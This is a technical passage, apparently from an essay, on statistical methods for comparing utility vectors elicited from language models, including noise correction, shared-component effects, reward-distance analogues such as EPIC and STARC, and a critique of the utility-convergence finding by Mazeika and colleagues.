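Direct comparison of choices does not separate differences in decisiveness from differences in content. The vectors K = (1, 0, −1) and L = (3, 0, −3) rank the outcomes identically, but their choice probabilities differ by 19 points on average. Two models with scores of (0.25, 0, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0, 0.25) have opposite rankings, yet their probabilities differ by only 16 points. Even two models that are truly indifferent will differ by about 12.5 points on average if each answers 20 times, because their answers are random.

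The rate of agreement on majority choices avoids the first problem. It is the share of pairs on which both models chose the same outcome more than half the time. K and L agree on every pair, however decisive each one is. But over all pairs and without ties, this rate equals (1 + τ)/2, so it has the same weakness as Kendall's τ, and counts a disagreement of 51 to 49 against 49 to 51 as much as one of 99 to 1 against 1 to 99. It also depends on which pairs the researcher asked about. An adaptive procedure selects mostly close pairs, on which models disagree more often, so agreement on those pairs will be lower than on all pairs.

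A compromise is to replace each probability P with 2P − 1 and compute the cosine similarity between the two models' lists. The new values run from −1 to 1, and they don't need centering because 0 already means indifference. A catastrophe can't dominate the result, since no entry exceeds 1 in magnitude, and near-indifferent pairs contribute little. K and L have a similarity of 0.98, so decisiveness has only a small effect.

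| Measure | A and B | E and F |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.79 | 0.999 |
| Spearman's ρ | −0.14 | 0.29 |
| Kendall's τ | −0.33 | 0.05 |
| Agreement on majority choices | 33% | 52% |
| Average difference in choice probability | 46 points | 5 points |
| Cosine similarity of 2P − 1 | −0.02 | 0.98 |

On all the direct measures, two models that both tend to answer A will appear to agree about the outcomes unless the analyst first averages the choices for each pair over both orders of presentation.

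Another way to use the choices is cross-prediction, which tests how well one model's fitted utilities predict choices by the other model that were held out of both fits. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of pairs in which the outcome with the higher utility for the first model is also the second model's majority choice. Accuracy requires neither a zero nor a unit for the utilities. The natural benchmark is the accuracy of the second model's own utilities on the same choices, which was 92.0 percent for GPT-4o in Mazeika and colleagues' data. If another model's utilities reached 90 percent on the same pairs, there would be little difference between the two models' choices left to explain.

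Accuracy ignores how strong each preference is, so some analysts may prefer the log likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the utilities assign to the observed choices. The choix package can compute it from any vector of scores, including another model's. But the log likelihood depends on the unit of the scores and is very sensitive to overconfidence. K's scores give an average loss (the negative log likelihood per choice) of 0.28 on L's choices, compared with 0.69 for guessing 50 percent every time. L's scores give a loss of 0.81 on K's choices, which is worse than guessing, although both models have the same ranking and relative spacing. The problem disappears if the analyst first multiplies the scores by a single factor λ, estimated on some of the second model's choices, and tests them on the rest.

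### How reward researchers solved a similar problem

Researchers who compare reward functions also have to ignore differences that don't affect behavior, and they have developed distances that do this. Multiplying a reward function by a positive number doesn't change which policies are best. Neither does potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Over a whole path, these additions cancel except for a term that depends on the starting state, which the agent can't influence.

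Gleave and colleagues designed a distance called EPIC that removes both differences. It first converts each reward function into a standard form. To the reward for each step, it adds the discounted average reward for leaving the new state, and it subtracts the average reward for leaving the old state and a constant. Any potential shaping cancels out in this step. EPIC then takes the Pearson correlation r between the two standardized functions over a chosen distribution of steps and converts it into a distance:

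distance = √((1 − r)/2)

The EPIC distance is 0 for equivalent reward functions and 1 for opposite ones. For utility vectors, only a constant has to be removed before correlating, so centering replaces EPIC's first step. Two utility vectors with a correlation of 0.8 would be 0.32 apart.

Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret, which is how much an agent loses, according to one reward function, by following the best policy for the other. The guarantee holds only if the chosen distribution covers the steps that matter. They illustrate this with a misleading reward function, Mirage, which matches the true one except near a rarely visited location. Its distance from the true function is 0.017 if the steps come from random behavior and 0.397 if they come from a mixture of random and expert behavior. Broad coverage also has drawbacks. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison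 of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC evaluates learned rewards on steps unlike those in their training data, where they are inaccurate. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that computing the standard form exactly requires access to all steps, which is feasible only in small environments.

In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) argue that EPIC removes too few of the differences between reward functions that don't affect policies. Moving reward between the states an action might lead to doesn't change any policy's value, as long as the action's average reward stays the same. STARC distances remove this difference too, then divide each reward function by a measure of its size before comparing them. The distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies the same way. Skalse and colleagues prove that STARC distances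 give upper and lower bounds on the worst possible regret, measured as a share of the difference in value between the best and worst policies, whereas EPIC has no such guarantee.

They tested 223 measures on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a STARC distance that used the same method of scaling and measuring. Switching that STARC distance to sums of absolute values raised the correlation to 0.873. Keeping EPIC's standard form but changing the scaling and distance lowered it from 0.778 to 0.052 in one case. So removing irrelevant differences is not enough, and the choice of scaling and distance also needs testing. Here, that choice can be tested against regret, because regret is what the distance is supposed to predict.

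An analyst can define a similar regret for utility vectors by supposing that the second model chooses between every pair of outcomes on behalf of the first. The regret is the sum of the first model's utility gaps on the pairs where the second would choose differently, divided by the sum of the first model's gaps on all pairs. The zero and the unit cancel, and the result ranges from 0 for the same order to 1 for the reverse. It is 29 percent for A and B, and 1.6 percent for E and F. It still depends on the spacing of the utilities. If the catastrophe had a score of −20 instead of −10, the 29 percent would fall to 17 percent.

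## Separating disagreement from noise and from the choice of outcomes

Similarity measures compare fitted utilities, which depend on a model's values but also on random variation in its answers and on the choice of outcomes. The random variation makes similar models look different, and a list full of obviously good and obviously bad outcomes makes different models look similar. Changing the zero, the unit or the coefficient corrects neither distortion.

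### How noise lowers a correlation

Suppose each fitted utility is the sum of an error and a true utility, meaning the value the fit would approach if the researcher kept asking the same kind of question. The reliability R of a vector is the share of its variance that comes from the true utilities:

R = var(true) / (var(true) + var(error))

If the errors of two models are unrelated to each other and to the utilities, they leave the covariance of the two vectors unchanged on average but add to the variance of each. A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations, so it shrinks:

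observed r = true r × √(R₁ × R₂)

| Reliability of the first model | Reliability of the second model | Observed correlation if the true one is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

If the underlying agreement were 0.9 among both weak and strong models, a study could therefore still find a correlation of 0.45 between weak models and 0.86 between strong ones, only because strong models answer more consistently.

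The formula can also rule out noise as the explanation for a low correlation. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) examined which questions language models answer differently when irrelevant text is added to the prompt, and found almost no correlation between models. The models really were affected on different questions, since on one benchmark noise would multiply a true correlation by at least 0.75, and a true value of 0.30 would still have appeared as 0.22 or more.

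The amount of sampling noise in fitted utilities depends on how many answers the researcher collected. In the design of Mazeika and colleagues, with twenty answers per pair, the Bradley-Terry score of a nearly indifferent model has an error of about 0.075. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, so that the model chooses between outcomes one standard deviation apart 57 to 43, the reliability is still 0.94. It falls to 0.5 only for a model that chooses between such outcomes 52 to 48. With two answers per pair, the reliability of the 57-to-43 model drops to 0.62. So in a large study, sampling noise alone matters mostly for models that answer almost at random. Repeating the same questions does not reduce other errors, such as those from an odd wording or a badly fitting choice model.

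### Estimating reliability

The usual method is to divide the answers at random into two halves, fit a utility vector to each, and correlate the two vectors. This correlation, h, is too low to serve as the reliability of the full data, because half as many answers give twice the error variance. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for that:

R = 2h / (1 + h)

If the halves correlate at 0.8, for example, the reliability of the full fit is 0.89.

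A single random split can give an unusually high or low estimate, so researchers average over many. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of human preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, fitted its preference model separately to each half of 100 random splits. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) used 1,000 splits of its human respondents and notes that the formula is only approximate for rank correlations.

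How the researcher splits the answers determines which errors count as noise. If both halves contain answers to the same pairs in the same wording, errors caused by the wording or the choice of pairs appear in both, and the estimated reliability is too high. At a sampling temperature of zero, which Zhou and Ackerman used to elicit preferences, splitting repeated answers would give a reliability of 1 for any model, so the researcher has to put different pairs in each half. To count the effect of wording as noise too, the researcher also has to use different wordings in each half.

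Mazeika and colleagues ran a related check. They translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, rephrased the request, changed the option labels and inserted long software engineering logs before the question. They report that the utilities fitted after each change correlated highly with the originals. They tested only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so the check doesn't cover weak models, where noise is most likely to distort a comparison.

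Split halves can also give matching estimates of a number that the data don't determine. If a catastrophe loses all 20 comparisons with another outcome, it loses all ten in each half, and a fit that adds half a count to each side gives a gap of 3.0 in both halves. The estimates match because of this correction, and the true gap could be far larger.

### Correcting for noise, and when the correction fails

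An analyst who knows both reliabilities can reverse the formula by dividing the observed correlation by √(R₁ × R₂). With reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.95, an observed 0.62 becomes 0.90. The divisor is also the highest correlation that two such noisy vectors should show. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), which compared how small language models represent categories internally, always reports the corrected value beside the raw one, because dividing by a small number amplifies any error in the raw correlation. A corrected value above 1 can arise by chance or because an assumption behind the formula is false.

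The assumption most likely to fail is that the two models' errors are unrelated. If the errors correlate at c, the observed correlation is

true r × √(R₁R₂) + c × √((1 − R₁)(1 − R₂))

Suppose two models have unrelated values and reliabilities of 0.5, but the same misleading phrases affect both, so c is 0.6. Their observed correlation is 0.3, and the correction doubles it to 0.6. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* (2020) shows more generally that error can raise a correlation as well as lower it, and that the simple correction is right only for uncorrelated additive errors.

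*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* measured this kind of inflation. Models agreed more when they received the same random sample of sentences than when they received different samples, by 0.035 (standard error 0.016) for the most reliable pair. An analyst can run the same test on utilities by having both models answer under every wording, then correlating the first model's utilities under one wording with the second model's under another. If the correlation is clearly higher when the wordings match, the models share errors that come from the wording. It is still important to use the same set of wordings for both models, as *Measured or Real?* (2026) also recommends, because otherwise a difference between prompts can look like a difference between models.

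Low reliability also makes corrected correlations imprecise. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* (2023) simulated psychological tests in which people must suppress an automatic response. The true correlation was 0.80, but the corrected estimates ranged from 0.38 to 1.72.

Utility vectors usually do better, because they have hundreds of entries. Moss (2026), in *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations*, gives a standard error for the corrected correlation that includes the uncertainty of the reliabilities themselves. The older Hunter–Schmidt interval treats the reliabilities as known, and in Moss's simulations it was too narrow when they came from small samples. If 500 outcomes are a random sample and each reliability comes from one split, Moss's formula gives these approximate 95 percent intervals for a corrected correlation of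 0.9:

| Reliability of both models | Observed correlation | Interval for the true correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.87 to 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.72 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | includes both 0 and 1 |

In the last case, the analyst can't tell from the data whether the preferences are identical or unrelated, and should leave the model out or collect more answers.

*Measured or Real?* suggests checking that both reliabilities are clearly above zero and then dividing by their upper confidence bounds, which deliberately undercorrects. This is cautious when the claim is that two models agree, but it favors the claim that strong models agree more than weak ones. In the table, dividing by the upper bounds (about 0.59 for the weak pair and 0.96 for the strong pair) gives 0.77 and 0.89, although the true correlations are the same. For a claim about convergence, it's safer to compare the ordinary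 corrected values, along with their intervals.

### Resampling answers and outcomes

An analyst with the raw data can get intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing samples with replacement from the data and recomputing the result. Moss notes that bootstrap intervals for corrected correlations have worked well in earlier research. For utilities, the analyst can resample answers to see how much the correlation would vary if the researcher asked the same questions again, or resample outcomes to see how much it would vary with a different list of outcomes of the same kind.

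To resample answers, the analyst redraws the 20 answers for each pair, refits both models and recomputes the correlation. Resampling adds more noise to the noise already in the original answers, so the resampled correlations are too low on average. With a true correlation of 0.9 and reliabilities of 0.5, the observed correlation is 0.45 but the resampled ones center on 0.30. The analyst should therefore use the spread of the resampled correlations, not their average. If the calculation includes reliability, the analyst has to split the answers into halves before resampling. Otherwise copies of the same answer can land in both halves and make them look more consistent than they are.

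Resampling outcomes is simpler. The analyst draws 500 entries with replacement, using the same draw for both models, and recomputes the correlation without refitting. Some outcomes will appear more than once, which is harmless for Pearson, but Kendall's τ would include comparisons between an outcome and its own copy. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2023), which deals with a similar problem in comparing patterns of brain activity, leaves these comparisons out. It also warns that resampling both factors at once in the obvious way counts some of the variance three times, which makes the intervals too wide.

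If the list contains groups of related outcomes, such as 1, 10 and 100 people saved from the same country, the analyst should draw whole groups. Drawing single outcomes would treat closely related outcomes as independent evidence and make the interval too narrow. Pairs of models are not independent evidence for a trend across models either. Twenty-three models form 253 pairs, but each model appears in 22 of them, so one unusual model can shift many correlations.

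### How the list sets the result

Resampling can't reveal what would happen with a different kind of list. Suppose every model's utility for an outcome is the sum of a shared part and an individual part. The shared part reflects what nearly any reader would say: $500,000 is better than $10, and an asteroid impact is bad. If the shared part carries a share q of each model's variance, and the individual parts correlate at d, then

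r = q + (1 − q)d

When q is 0.8, two models whose individual preferences are unrelated correlate at 0.8, and two whose individual preferences are exactly opposite still correlate at 0.6. Differences in individual preferences can therefore only move the correlation between 0.6 and 1.

The shared part may also grow with capability, because a model has to understand a description to recognize a disaster in it. If weak models had a q of 0.4 and strong ones a q of 0.8, similarity would double with no change in how far the models' individual preferences agree. Unlike the effect of noise, this would be a real increase in agreement, but it would reflect better reading of the outcomes at least as much as any convergence on contested values.

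Zhou and Ackerman's lists show this clearly. In three of their four domains, each outcome combines a group with a number, such as 60 giant pandas saved from dying or 1,000 people from a named country saved from terminal illness. They fitted utilities to 168 such outcomes for religions, 156 for animals and 150 for countries, along with 136 policies that have no numbers to order. All seven models ordered quantities within a single religion, species or country almost perfectly (0.9998 on average), with no average below 0.9979 in any domain.

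Even a tiny preference for larger numbers would produce a perfect order within each group, so that order doesn't show that quantity dominates the utilities. The highest and lowest outcomes are more informative. For religions, the top three outcomes for each of the seven models are all rescues of 1,000 people, and the bottom three are all rescues of one person. DeepSeek V3.2 gives saving 1,000 Christians its highest utility, +2.49, and saving one Christian one of its lowest, −2.57. For animals, though, the three lowest outcomes for Qwen3.6 Plus are saving 1, 2 and 60 cockroaches, so here the species matters more than the number.

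Suppose a model's utility for saving N members of a group is ln(N) plus a preference for that group, and that these preferences have a standard deviation of 1 across groups. If such a list contains each group at quantities of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, the variance of ln(N) is 6.6, so quantity accounts for 87 percent of the total variance of 7.6.

| Two models' preferences between groups | Correlation with four quantities per group | Correlation with one quantity per group |
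|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Unrelated | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| Exactly opposite | 0.74 | −1.00 |

Two models that favour exactly opposite religions would still have a correlation of 0.74. A researcher could raise the correlation further by adding rescues of 10,000 people to the list. Using rank correlations does little to prevent this, because rescues of more people usually rank higher, whichever group those people belong to.

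Zhou and Ackerman's study was designed to test whether preferred outcomes motivate a model to write better, not to measure similarity between models, so this is not a flaw in it. Each writing prompt had two versions, one offering an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other offering an outcome from the bottom third. Judges who did not know which outcome had been offered chose the text written for the higher-ranked one in 51.2 percent of the cases they decided, which is indistinguishable from chance. Text written after an explicit request to try hard won 76.8 percent of its comparisons, so the models could write better and the judges could notice the difference.

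Zhou and Ackerman did not match the two outcomes for quantity, so in the three domains with numbers, the better outcome often saved more lives. The models all agree that saving more lives is better, yet the prospect of doing so did not make them write better. A high correlation between two utility vectors is therefore evidence that the models answer forced choices similarly, but weak evidence that they would act alike.

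### Removing what all models share

The most transparent remedy is to compare models on outcomes that differ only in the attribute being studied. To compare attitudes to nationality, the analyst can hold the number of people constant and correlate the models' utilities across countries. If the list already contains several quantities, the analyst can fit a curve of utility against ln(N) for each group, as Mazeika and colleagues did for their exchange rates, and compare the curves' values at one quantity. If the list mixes domains, the analyst can similarly compute a separate correlation within each domain, after centering the utilities again.

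For outcomes without such structure, an analyst can use the consensus vector to estimate the shared part, subtract it from each model's z-scored vector, and correlate the residuals. Each residual shows how a model departs from the average.

These correlations need a different baseline. For every outcome, the residuals of k models sum to zero, so if one model is above the average, the others must be below it on balance. The variance of that sum is also zero. If each residual has variance v and each pair has covariance c, then

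kv + k(k − 1)c = 0

and so c/v = −1/(k − 1). With five unrelated models, the residuals correlate at about −0.25. With two models, they correlate at exactly −1, however similar the models are. With 23 models, the figure is only −0.05. A reader who takes −0.25 as a sign of opposed values would be mistaken.

When the residuals of k models have similar variances, their average correlation is about −1/(k − 1), whether the models started out nearly identical or entirely different. It would be about −0.25 for five weak models and for five strong ones. Residuals can therefore show which pairs are closer than others in the same set, but not whether the set as a whole agrees.

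Brain researchers have encountered the same problem. In *The consequences of subtracting the mean pattern in fMRI multivariate correlation analyses*, Garrido, Vaziri-Pashkam and colleagues (2013) simulated brain responses to faces and houses that correlated at 0.3. Subtracting the average of the two changed the correlation to −1. They had given only faces a reliable pattern of their own, but houses appeared just as reliable after the subtraction, because subtracting the average added a sign-reversed copy of the face pattern to the data for houses. They conclude that the average is a poor estimate of what the conditions share, since it also contains what is specific to each, and recommend skipping the subtraction in most analyses.

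One unusual language model can have this effect on a whole comparison. Suppose four models have the same utility vector and a fifth correlates with them at 0.95. Subtracting the consensus vector leaves the four correlated with each other at 1 and with the fifth at −1, which makes a small difference look like total opposition. Several models from one developer can similarly distort the result by pulling the consensus toward themselves.

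Leaving the two compared models out of the average reverses the bias instead of removing it. Both residuals then contain the same subtracted average, so unrelated models correlate at +1/(k − 1), or +0.25 for five models. It is better to divide the remaining models into two groups and subtract one group's average from the first model and the other group's from the second. If the individual parts are independent and the shared part is equally large in every model, the expected correlation between unrelated models is zero. This method requires enough models to make both averages reasonably stable.

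Subtracting the shared part also makes noise a larger share of the remaining variance. Suppose a vector has a reliability of 0.95 and the shared part supplies 80 percent of its true variance. If the total variance is 1, the individual part contributes 0.19 and noise contributes 0.05, so the individual part has a reliability of 0.79. If the vector's reliability is 0.8 instead, the individual part's reliability is 0.44. Comparisons within a domain have the same problem when the domain's outcomes have similar utilities. The analyst therefore has to estimate reliability again, subtracting the shared part separately in each half of the answers.

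### Different assumptions about the world

Two models can have the same goals but different utilities because their beliefs differ. Mazeika and colleagues list the unspecified background of their prompts as a limitation of their study because it makes utilities from different models "not perfectly comparable". They found little distortion in practice, but suggest that giving all models the same starting point could strengthen conclusions, particularly about convergence.

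Utilities can also differ because models make different predictions about an outcome's consequences. For example, one outcome on the list is the Federal Reserve raising interest rates by 2 percent to combat inflation. Two models that give the same weight to prices and jobs may assign it different utilities because they predict different effects on unemployment.

No normalization can remove the effect of different beliefs on fitted utilities. Suppose two models have identical values, but different beliefs raise the second model's utility for a random 5 percent of outcomes by two standard deviations. The correlation between their utilities is then 0.92 instead of 1. Correcting for noise doesn't help either, because the second model's beliefs are the same every time it answers, so the distortion appears in both halves of the data.

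Shared beliefs can have the opposite effect. If capable models learn the same facts from similar training data, their utilities may become more alike because the models predict the same consequences, regardless of what they value.

A researcher can reduce the problem by describing the starting point in the prompt, for example by giving the date and saying that cancer has no general cure. Adding this background changes the question, so both models need to answer the new version. The researcher could also ask each model separately whether an outcome has already happened and what it would lead to, then recompute the correlation without the outcomes on which the models' beliefs differ.

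### When a model has more than one ordering

All the methods so far assume that one utility vector describes a model. Chawla and colleagues tested this assumption with seven open-weight models of 7 to 35 billion parameters. The models compared 50 items in each of four tasks: which of two jokes is funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which city has more inhabitants, and which isotope has the longer half-life. Each model received every pair in four wordings and both orders, with random letters as labels.

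The test relies on strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, it should choose x over z at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Any utility model with one score per item and the same noise for every item has this property. Chawla and colleagues measured the average shortfall over all sets of three items and compared it with the shortfall in choices simulated from a single ordering. The observed shortfall was larger in nearly every case, even when they analysed each wording and order separately, so a mixture of prompts can't explain it. For example, GPT-OSS 20B favoured sacrificing a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

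The test does not rule out a Thurstonian model whose σ varies between outcomes. Suppose x has a mean of 2 and a σ of 3, while y and z have means of 1 and 0 and a σ of 0.1. Then x beats y 63 percent of the time and y beats z almost always, but x beats z only 75 percent of the time. This violates strong stochastic transitivity even though each outcome has a single mean. But unequal noise can't produce a full cycle like the one with the athlete, because the outcome with the higher mean still wins more than half the time.

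Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model contains several consistent orderings and draws one for each question. They fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models, each with its own scores, a weight, and a probability of answering at random. From the weights they computed an effective number of orderings, which is 1 if a single ordering has all the weight. In the car dilemmas, it ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. For human respondents it was 2.57, and the ordering with the most weight (59 percent) favors sparing children and pregnant women, while another (26 percent) favors sparing doctors and executives.

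The mixture often predicted held-out pairs better than a single ordering did, especially for the car dilemmas and half-lives. It also changed the comparison between models:

| Models compared on the car dilemmas | Aggregate rankings | Component orderings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 35B and GPT-OSS 20B | similar | some disagree |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS 20B | dissimilar | some agree |
| Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS 20B | similar | similar |
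| OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B | dissimilar | mostly dissimilar |

Models can disagree in aggregate even when they share the same components. In an extreme case, two models both contain an ordering and its exact reverse, but the first uses the original ordering for 70 percent of questions and the second uses it for only 30 percent. The first model then favours the original order in every pair and the second favours the reverse, so their rank correlation is −1. Both would also seem indecisive, since each would choose its favoured outcome in a pair only 70 percent of the time. With enough answers, both would still have high reliability, because repeated measurements would give the same averages.

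The evidence that models' preferences split into several orderings is weaker than the evidence that a single ordering fits them poorly. In the car dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B has one component and an excess shortfall of 3.3 percentage points, while GPT-OSS 20B has nearly four components and a smaller excess shortfall of 2.6 points. Something other than a mixture must therefore account for at least part of the inconsistency. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish several orderings from noise that is correlated across comparisons, and that they have no independent check on what the components mean. On simulated data, their method recovered up to four orderings well but did worse with five, and DeepSeek's 4.89 is close to five.

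Multiple orderings also appear on factual questions. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranks Denver third-largest of the 50 cities in two of its components and 41st in its main one. This difference reflects confusion about Denver's size rather than a conflict of values, and some components in the moral task may also reflect confusion.

One vector may still summarize a broad list of outcomes well. Mazeika and colleagues found that fewer than 1 percent of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes formed a cycle in the largest models they tested. The people in the car dilemmas, by contrast, differ only in features like age, occupation and whether they are crossing legally. So a single vector is most doubtful within a narrow, contested domain, which is also where analysts have to look once they have removed what all models share.

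## What published comparisons show once their normalization is examined

In the best-known comparison of fitted utilities, Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models' utilities grow more alike as the models become more capable. They call this utility convergence and suspect that overlapping training data is one of its causes. Most normalization problems don't threaten the result. It is harder to tell how much of the trend comes from weak models misunderstanding the outcomes.

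### The convergence result

Mazeika and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between every pair of models' utilities for 500 outcomes and arranged the results in a matrix ordered by MMLU score, from Qwen2.5 0.5B at the weak end to GPT-4o at the strong end. The 21 models are eight versions of Meta's Llama, seven of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, three of Google's Gemma 2 and three models from OpenAI. The matrix shows the cosines as colors, without numbers, and similarity rises toward the strong end.

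Their second measure is the spread between similar models. For each model, they took the four others with the closest MMLU scores, computed the standard deviation of each outcome's utility across the five, and averaged these over the outcomes. The average falls as MMLU scores rise, with a correlation of −97.6 percent.

All these models date from 2023 and 2024, so the trend may not hold among current models. Repeating the analysis on current models would also require a measure of capability other than MMLU. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index because many of its 20 models score near the top of MMLU.

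### Evidence that the vectors were centered

Mazeika and colleagues call the cosines "correlations" when they describe the trend, and in an appendix they describe matrices of Pearson correlations as similar to the cosine matrix. Both descriptions are accurate if the vectors have a mean of zero, but they do not state in the paper how they set the zero or the unit. They have released their code, but the normalization used for the published matrix remains unconfirmed.

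The paper gives some clues about whether its utilities were normalized. Its test of how stable the utilities are under rewording used random vectors for comparison, with values between −3 and 3 to match the scale of the real utilities. Z-scored utilities would have a similar range, since they are centered on zero and 500 draws from a standard normal distribution typically have extremes close to −3 and 3. The paper also reports having "aligned the mean utility values" before computing the correlations for this test, which could mean either centering the utilities or matching up the outcomes.

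The blog post *Extracting Utility Functions from LLMs* reimplements their method and z-scores the means inside the fit, dividing the variances by the square of the same factor. Someone else wrote this code, so it is only weak evidence about the original, but it does show how a centered fit can yield an uncentered vector. The post fits utilities to 200 lotteries over 19 basic outcomes, then computes the utilities of the outcomes themselves. The lotteries' utilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while the outcomes' utilities have a mean of −0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.80. An offset this small would raise a positive cosine similarity by less than 0.02.

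An offset would have to be very large to create the convergence trend. Turning a correlation of 0.5 into a cosine of 0.9 would require both models' mean utilities to be two standard deviations from zero, on the same side. Roughly normal utilities would then run from about −1 to 5 standard deviations, which doesn't match a range of −3 to 3.

Comparing with random vectors can't rule out a shared offset. The random vectors have a mean close to zero, so their cosine with any real vector would be near zero even if all the real vectors shared a large offset. A better check is to shuffle the entries of one real vector and compute its cosine with another. Shuffling destroys agreement about the outcomes but keeps the mean, so a cosine clearly above zero would indicate a shared offset. With 500 outcomes, chance alone produces values of about 0.045 in either direction.

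### Two plots of the same trend

The plot of the spread is consistent with z-scored vectors. The earlier formula for the variance between models implies that five z-scored vectors with a mean correlation of r̄ have a root-mean-square spread of √(0.8(1 − r̄)), which is 0.63 when r̄ is 0.5 and 0.20 when r̄ is 0.95. The plot's vertical axis runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.7.

If this inference is right, the spread largely repeats the information in the cosines, and the correlation of −97.6 percent is not a second piece of evidence for convergence. The plot does add that even the weakest models seem to agree to some extent. Five unrelated z-scored vectors would have a spread of 0.89, which is beyond the range of the plot's axis. A spread of 0.7 implies a mean correlation of about 0.4, or nearer 0.3 if we account for an average of standard deviations being slightly lower than their root-mean-square.

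The correlation of −97.6 percent also makes the trend look tighter than it is. Models next to each other in the ranking share most of their neighbours, so their plotted values come largely from the same data. Twenty-one models form only four non-overlapping groups of five. If each model followed a steady trend plus its own independent noise, averaging over five models would turn a correlation of −0.90 into about −0.98. Mazeika and colleagues give no confidence interval for the correlation they report.

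A shared developer is unlikely to explain why the strong models agree more than the weak ones. Three of the five strongest and three of the five weakest are Llama models, so both groups have the same number of same-developer pairs. The three strong Llama models are all Llama 3, while the weak three come from two generations, which could account for a little of the difference.

### What could still explain the trend

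Differences in unit can't explain the pattern in the matrix, because cosine similarity doesn't depend on them. They could affect the spread if the vectors were not z-scored, but probably in the wrong direction, since the utilities of more decisive models would lie further apart.

In a related check, Mazeika and colleagues refitted the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini at several sampling temperatures and found correlations above 0.99. This is good evidence that temperature doesn't change the relative positions of the outcomes. But correlation ignores the unit, so this check has the same limitation: it can't show whether the unit changed.

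Noise in the small models is a better candidate, and we can estimate it from how well the fitted utilities predict held-out choices. The axis of the accuracy plot starts at 65 percent, so we assume the weakest models are only that accurate. Each outcome appears in about 36 pairs. If a model's errors are independent from pair to pair, most of them cancel out, and its utilities still have a reliability of about 0.85. Two such models with a true correlation of 0.95 would have a measured correlation of 0.81. In the spread plot, the correlation for the weakest models appears to be 0.3 or 0.4, so independent noise explains only a small part of the gap.

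Consistent misreading could explain much more. A small model might react to the word "poverty" and reject a fall in poverty every time that option appears. Correcting for reliability would not remove such errors, just as it would not remove the effects of unusual assumptions about the starting state of the world. As models improve, they would make fewer such mistakes and their utilities would become more similar, even if they disagreed as much as before on questions they all understand.

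Still, high agreement among the strongest models requires an explanation. Normalization can't produce it, because centering and scaling leave two unrelated vectors with a correlation near zero. Independent noise would lower it. Obvious outcomes can raise it, but Mazeika and colleagues also mapped preferences over 150 policy proposals, few of which have obvious answers. Most language models lie close together on this map, while the simulated politicians are widely scattered, so the models' agreement about policy can't be explained by everyone giving the same answers. However, the map does not show that the models' resemblance grows with capability.

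### Simulated politicians as a yardstick

A correlation of 0.9 between two sets of utilities means little until we know how strongly utilities correlate for people with known differences. Mazeika and colleagues had a language model answer the questions in the role of various US politicians and correlated the resulting utilities. The highest correlation, 0.98, was between Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who are both on the American left. The lowest, 0.13, was between Sanders and Donald Trump.

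These figures are easier to interpret as distances between z-scored vectors. Sanders and Trump are 6.6 times as far apart as Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez. Two language models with a correlation of 0.5 would be about three quarters as far apart as Sanders and Trump, and two with a correlation of 0.95 about a quarter as far.

The lowest figure, the correlation of 0.13 between Sanders and Trump, also limits how much of the agreement between language models can come from outcomes that everyone judges alike. If Sanders and Trump are exact opposites on everything except a part of their utilities that all respondents share, that part makes up 57 percent of the variance. If they are unrelated on the rest, it makes up 13 percent. Two language models with an overall correlation of 0.95 would then correlate at 0.89 on the remainder in the first case and at 0.94 in the second. By this measure, the agreement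 between strong models extends well beyond the preferences that everyone shares.

This argument depends on the politicians and the language models having judged the same outcomes. The example prompt for the politicians uses two outcomes of the general kind, saving a child from terminal illness and saving OpenAI's model weights from deletion, but the paper doesn't state which list lies behind the correlations. Llama 3.3 70B probably simulated every politician, as it did for the policy map. If so, the simulated politicians would all share its reading of the outcomes and its beliefs about their consequences, which would raise their correlations. The model may also have exaggerated their political differences, which would lower the correlation between Sanders and Trump. The real politicians could therefore be closer together or further apart than the simulated ones.

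### Comparisons since then

Wang and colleagues compared models from ten providers and required each model to carry out the task it chose. In one experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer, from a set of 200 questions in ten categories. In another, they chose between professional tasks from nine industry sectors. Wang and colleagues fitted Bradley-Terry models with a penalty on large scores, which centers the scores. They also included a separate term for position bias, which avoids compressing the scale as averaging over both orders does. They report the scores in Elo points, the unit of chess ratings. A model's favorite and least favorite categories are typically 600 points apart, which means a 97 percent probability of choosing the favorite.

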